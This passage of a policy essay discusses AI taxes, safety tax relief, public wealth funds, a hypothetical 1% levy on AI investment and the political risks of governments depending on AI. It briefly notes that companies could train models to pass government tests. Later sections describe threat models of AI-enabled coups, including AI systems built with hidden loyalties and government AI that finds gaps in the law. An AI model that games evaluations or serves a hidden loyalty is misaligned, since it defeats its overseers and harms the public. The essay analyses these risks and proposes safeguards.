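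A cruder tax could depend on things officials can check, such as how well a company protects its model weights or how a model performs in AISI's tests. A company would then save money by improving its security, even if nobody knew exactly how much danger this removed. But it would also have an incentive to train models to pass the tests. Like any tax, this one couldn't replace a ban, because some companies would choose to pay it.

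Tax relief would reward spending on AI safety without directly slowing anything else. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting a company deduct an extra 50% of a safety researcher's salary from its taxable profit. At the American federal rate of 21%, this would cut the after-tax cost of a $1 million salary from $790,000 to $685,000, or by 13%. A company making a loss would save nothing until it had taxable profits.

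If companies already spent $1 billion a year on safety salaries (again an invented figure), the relief would cost $105 million even if it led to no new research. Companies would also relabel other work as safety research. OpenAI's method of training models on human preferences began as safety research and made ChatGPT a better product, so OpenAI could have honestly claimed relief for it. The LessWrong post concludes that the idea has more problems than benefits so far. A grant programme can at least choose projects that companies have little reason to fund themselves.

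### Public stakes and the companies' own proposals

A government could own part of AI companies instead of taxing them every year. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies that would start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposes a fund, paid for by technology companies, to support workers, infrastructure and the environment. Korinek and Lockwood like public shareholdings because they can raise money without discouraging investment. These holdings also act as insurance, since they pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it replaces most workers.

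The effect on safety depends on how the fund gets its shares and how freely it can vote them. Buying newly issued shares would give the companies money to build more data centres, while receiving existing ones would not. When the American government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar stake in an AI developer would give the public dividends but no say over when to release a model.

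Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 suggests higher taxes on top capital gains, corporate income or sustained returns from AI, and possibly taxes related to automated labour. Fortune says the paper also proposes a national wealth fund that AI companies would help to start. According to the software firm Eastgate Software, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) offered ideas for further study, including taxes on compute or tokens and wealth funds with stakes in AI companies, but Anthropic endorsed none of them.

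In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out responses to American unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. It proposes expanding unemployment insurance at 10% and seeking new tax revenue only at the unprecedented level. Bloomberg Law reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said a tax on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax might then have to fund a basic income.

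Companies that ask for higher taxes on themselves deserve some credit, but these proposals also suit their interests. Unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published its plan, so the taxes in it may be many years away or never come. A higher capital gains tax would fall on investors in every industry. Both companies had also announced steps towards going public, according to Fortune. Investors can take a warning that AI may replace most workers as a sign that the product is powerful. The academic work isn't fully independent either. Korinek sits unpaid on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Brookings, which published Korinek and Lockwood's paper, says the company had no input into the paper.

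All these tax proposals are mainly about income. A company would owe the same tax whether its models were carefully tested or not.

### A hypothetical 1% levy

A 1% US levy on the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 would raise $7.25 billion if investment did not fall. That is about eighty times the combined yearly budgets of the American and British testing institutes (before Britain's recent increase) and nearly a fifth of the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, but only 0.1% of federal spending.

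The table shows what might happen if the companies responded. As in the previous section's example, all investment counts as work on capability, and the companies otherwise spend $1 billion on safety. That figure is invented, and so are the responses, since nobody has measured how the companies would respond.

| Response to the levy | Total investment | Revenue | Capability to safety, if all revenue funds safety | Same, if none does |
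|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $725 billion | $7.25 billion | 88 to 1 | 725 to 1 |
| Customers pay the full cost through higher prices | $725 billion | $7.25 billion | 88 to 1 | 725 to 1 |
| A tenth of investment moves abroad and escapes the levy | $725 billion | $6.5 billion | 96 to 1 | 725 to 1 |
| Companies invest 5% less | $689 billion | $6.9 billion | 87 to 1 | 689 to 1 |
| Companies halve their own safety spending | $725 billion | $7.25 billion | 94 to 1 | 1,450 to 1 |

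How the government spends the money matters far more than how the companies react. Even a 5% fall in investment, which is a large response to a 1% levy, barely changes the balance. If investment were growing by half each year, that fall would set the companies back by less than two months. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about inequality. In its model, a tax on capital reduces inequality in the short run if the government pays the proceeds to everyone as a basic income, but increases it if the proceeds subsidise AI.

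If customers pay the levy, it will raise costs for hospitals and safety researchers as well as for people using AI for hacking. Higher prices may still reduce harmful use a little. Moving data centres abroad is worse for safety than the table suggests, because they may then be beyond the reach of American inspectors as well as tax collectors. Few companies would move because of a 1% tax alone, and some of the $725 billion already goes to data centres in other countries.

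The fourth column is also too optimistic. AI safety has few experienced researchers, so spending $7 billion on it in one year would mostly raise their pay. Goolsbee found the same effect when research budgets grew. A government could, for example, spend some of the money on better computer security and vaccine factories, which need fewer of these researchers. But unless the law reserves the revenue for safety, Congress can spend it on anything, as Faivre and Cen note.

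### A treasury that needs AI to grow

A government that depends on AI revenue has a reason not to slow AI down. That reason is weak under the 1% levy, because halting all of the taxed investment for six months would cost the Treasury about $3.6 billion. It would be much stronger if AI taxes had replaced lost wage taxes and supplied a third of the $4.9 trillion the federal government collects each year. A six-month pause that halved this AI revenue would then cost about $400 billion, almost half the defence budget. An official who asked for the pause would be asking the Treasury to cut pensions or borrow heavily because of a danger that might not exist.

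American states' dependence on tobacco money gave them an interest in the industry's survival but didn't stop them from regulating it. In 1998 cigarette makers agreed to pay most states large sums every year. The payments depended partly on cigarette sales, and several states borrowed against them. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond to appeal a verdict. The company said it might go bankrupt, and attorneys general from more than thirty states supported a smaller bond. But many of the same states raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in public places, and smoking kept falling.

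There is already a small example with AI. When President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, he said the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia's lobbying and trade policy probably mattered more than the money, but a payment to the government was part of the deal to loosen an export control that officials had justified on security grounds.

Governments would depend on AI somewhat even without a special tax, because its growth raises ordinary tax revenue and share prices. They can limit this dependence by saving revenue from AI instead of spending it right away. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year, so a bad year for oil does not force immediate spending cuts.

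A safety agency needs similar protection. If it received 1% of AI investment, its budget would shrink whenever it persuaded companies to slow down. The fees that pay for American tobacco regulation avoid this problem. The law fixes the total and divides it among companies by market share, so the regulator gets the same amount even if people smoke less. Congress could fund the American testing centre the same way, by dividing a fixed sum among AI companies.

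### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Taxation also gives citizens some power over their rulers. A government that needs people's taxes and labour has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and avoid provoking a strike. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to do most human work would remove that reason. They compare the result with countries that live on oil or minerals, where rulers can neglect the public because they don't depend on it for income.

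In "The Intelligence Curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect companies to automate junior jobs first and work upwards until even exceptionally talented people can't compete. Capital, natural resources and control of AI would then matter far more than people. Governments and companies would gain little from investing in the public, and most people could lose their power gradually or all at once. Drago told the Limitless Podcast that the incentive to neglect people is strong but that neglect isn't guaranteed.

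The incentive matters for safety because rulers in Besley and Persson's model buy public goods only if they give enough weight to people outside their own group. If part of that weight comes from needing those people's work, automation would reduce it, and revenue that might have paid for vaccines could go to the rulers' supporters. Rulers would still want protection from a catastrophe that threatened them, but they might be content with vaccines and shelters for themselves.

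The comparison with oil states is debatable. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that reliance on natural resources did not generally lead to dictatorship, although other researchers disagree. Norway is rich in oil and very democratic, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still relies on taxes from its citizens. In 2023, personal income tax, social security contributions and value-added tax made up 63% of its tax revenue, according to the OECD. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large income from oil, but not whether they would survive if the government no longer needed its citizens.

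Retired people are a better counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Votes could protect unemployed people in the same way if governments keep holding fair elections and leave office when they lose. That depends partly on whether soldiers, police and officials would refuse to help a leader ignore the result.

Drago and Laine want to bring institutions closer to the people they serve, but they don't think these reforms would last if people had no economic value. They therefore also want to spread technology that keeps people useful. However, spreading powerful technology may help someone cause havoc, and the fear of havoc gives governments a reason to centralise power. Protective technology, such as cheap vaccines and secure software, could make widely available AI less dangerous and so weaken the case for government control over who may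 use it.

### Replacing officials with AI

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, and their coup failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the obstacle of troops who refuse orders. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him alone. Someone could also build a hidden loyalty into systems many institutions use, or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI for planning and hacking. A single national AI project, like the one Aschenbrenner proposed, would increase this last danger by putting the most capable models under one authority.

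The Forethought researchers recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against such uses, that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the best systems. Research on detecting hidden loyalties would be a good use of the levy, since anyone planning a coup is unlikely to fund it.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, applies the same concern to the American civil service. Officials swear to uphold the Constitution, may face prosecution for breaking the law, and care about their reputations after they leave government. An AI system could do the work of a whole department without any of these reasons to refuse an order. LawAI imagines one that finds possible crimes by combining public camera footage, intelligence, purchased data and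 information people have already given the government, such as mortgage applications. It might catch many real criminals, but a president could use it against his opponents and ignore crimes by his friends.

LawAI supports building government AI that refuses illegal orders, but thinks this safeguard isn't enough because a clever system could find gaps in the law. It proposes that Congress also prohibit AI by default in the riskiest areas, such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. The president could request an exception for a particular system by describing the system, its safeguards and its test results, and Congress would vote on the request as an ordinary bill. Narrow AI tools and testing would be approved in advance. Officials who deliberately broke the ban could face criminal penalties. A new research office would give each party in Congress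 its own technical staff.

These rules would limit some of the benefits of automation. An agency that used AI for most of its testing could examine many more models with the same staff, so the government would need less revenue for the same protection. LawAI agrees that the state needs to use AI to remain capable, and would let many agencies use it. For example, a ban on automated criminal investigation could still allow AISI's American counterpart to test a chatbot with AI.

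LawAI also admits that Congress is gridlocked and may handle technical decisions badly. A default prohibition would make gridlock less dangerous here than in company regulation. If Congress can't agree on the FRONTIER Act, developers carry on without it, but if it couldn't agree to allow an automated police investigator, human detectives would keep the job. But Congress would first have to pass the prohibition, and the president, whose powers it limits, could veto it.
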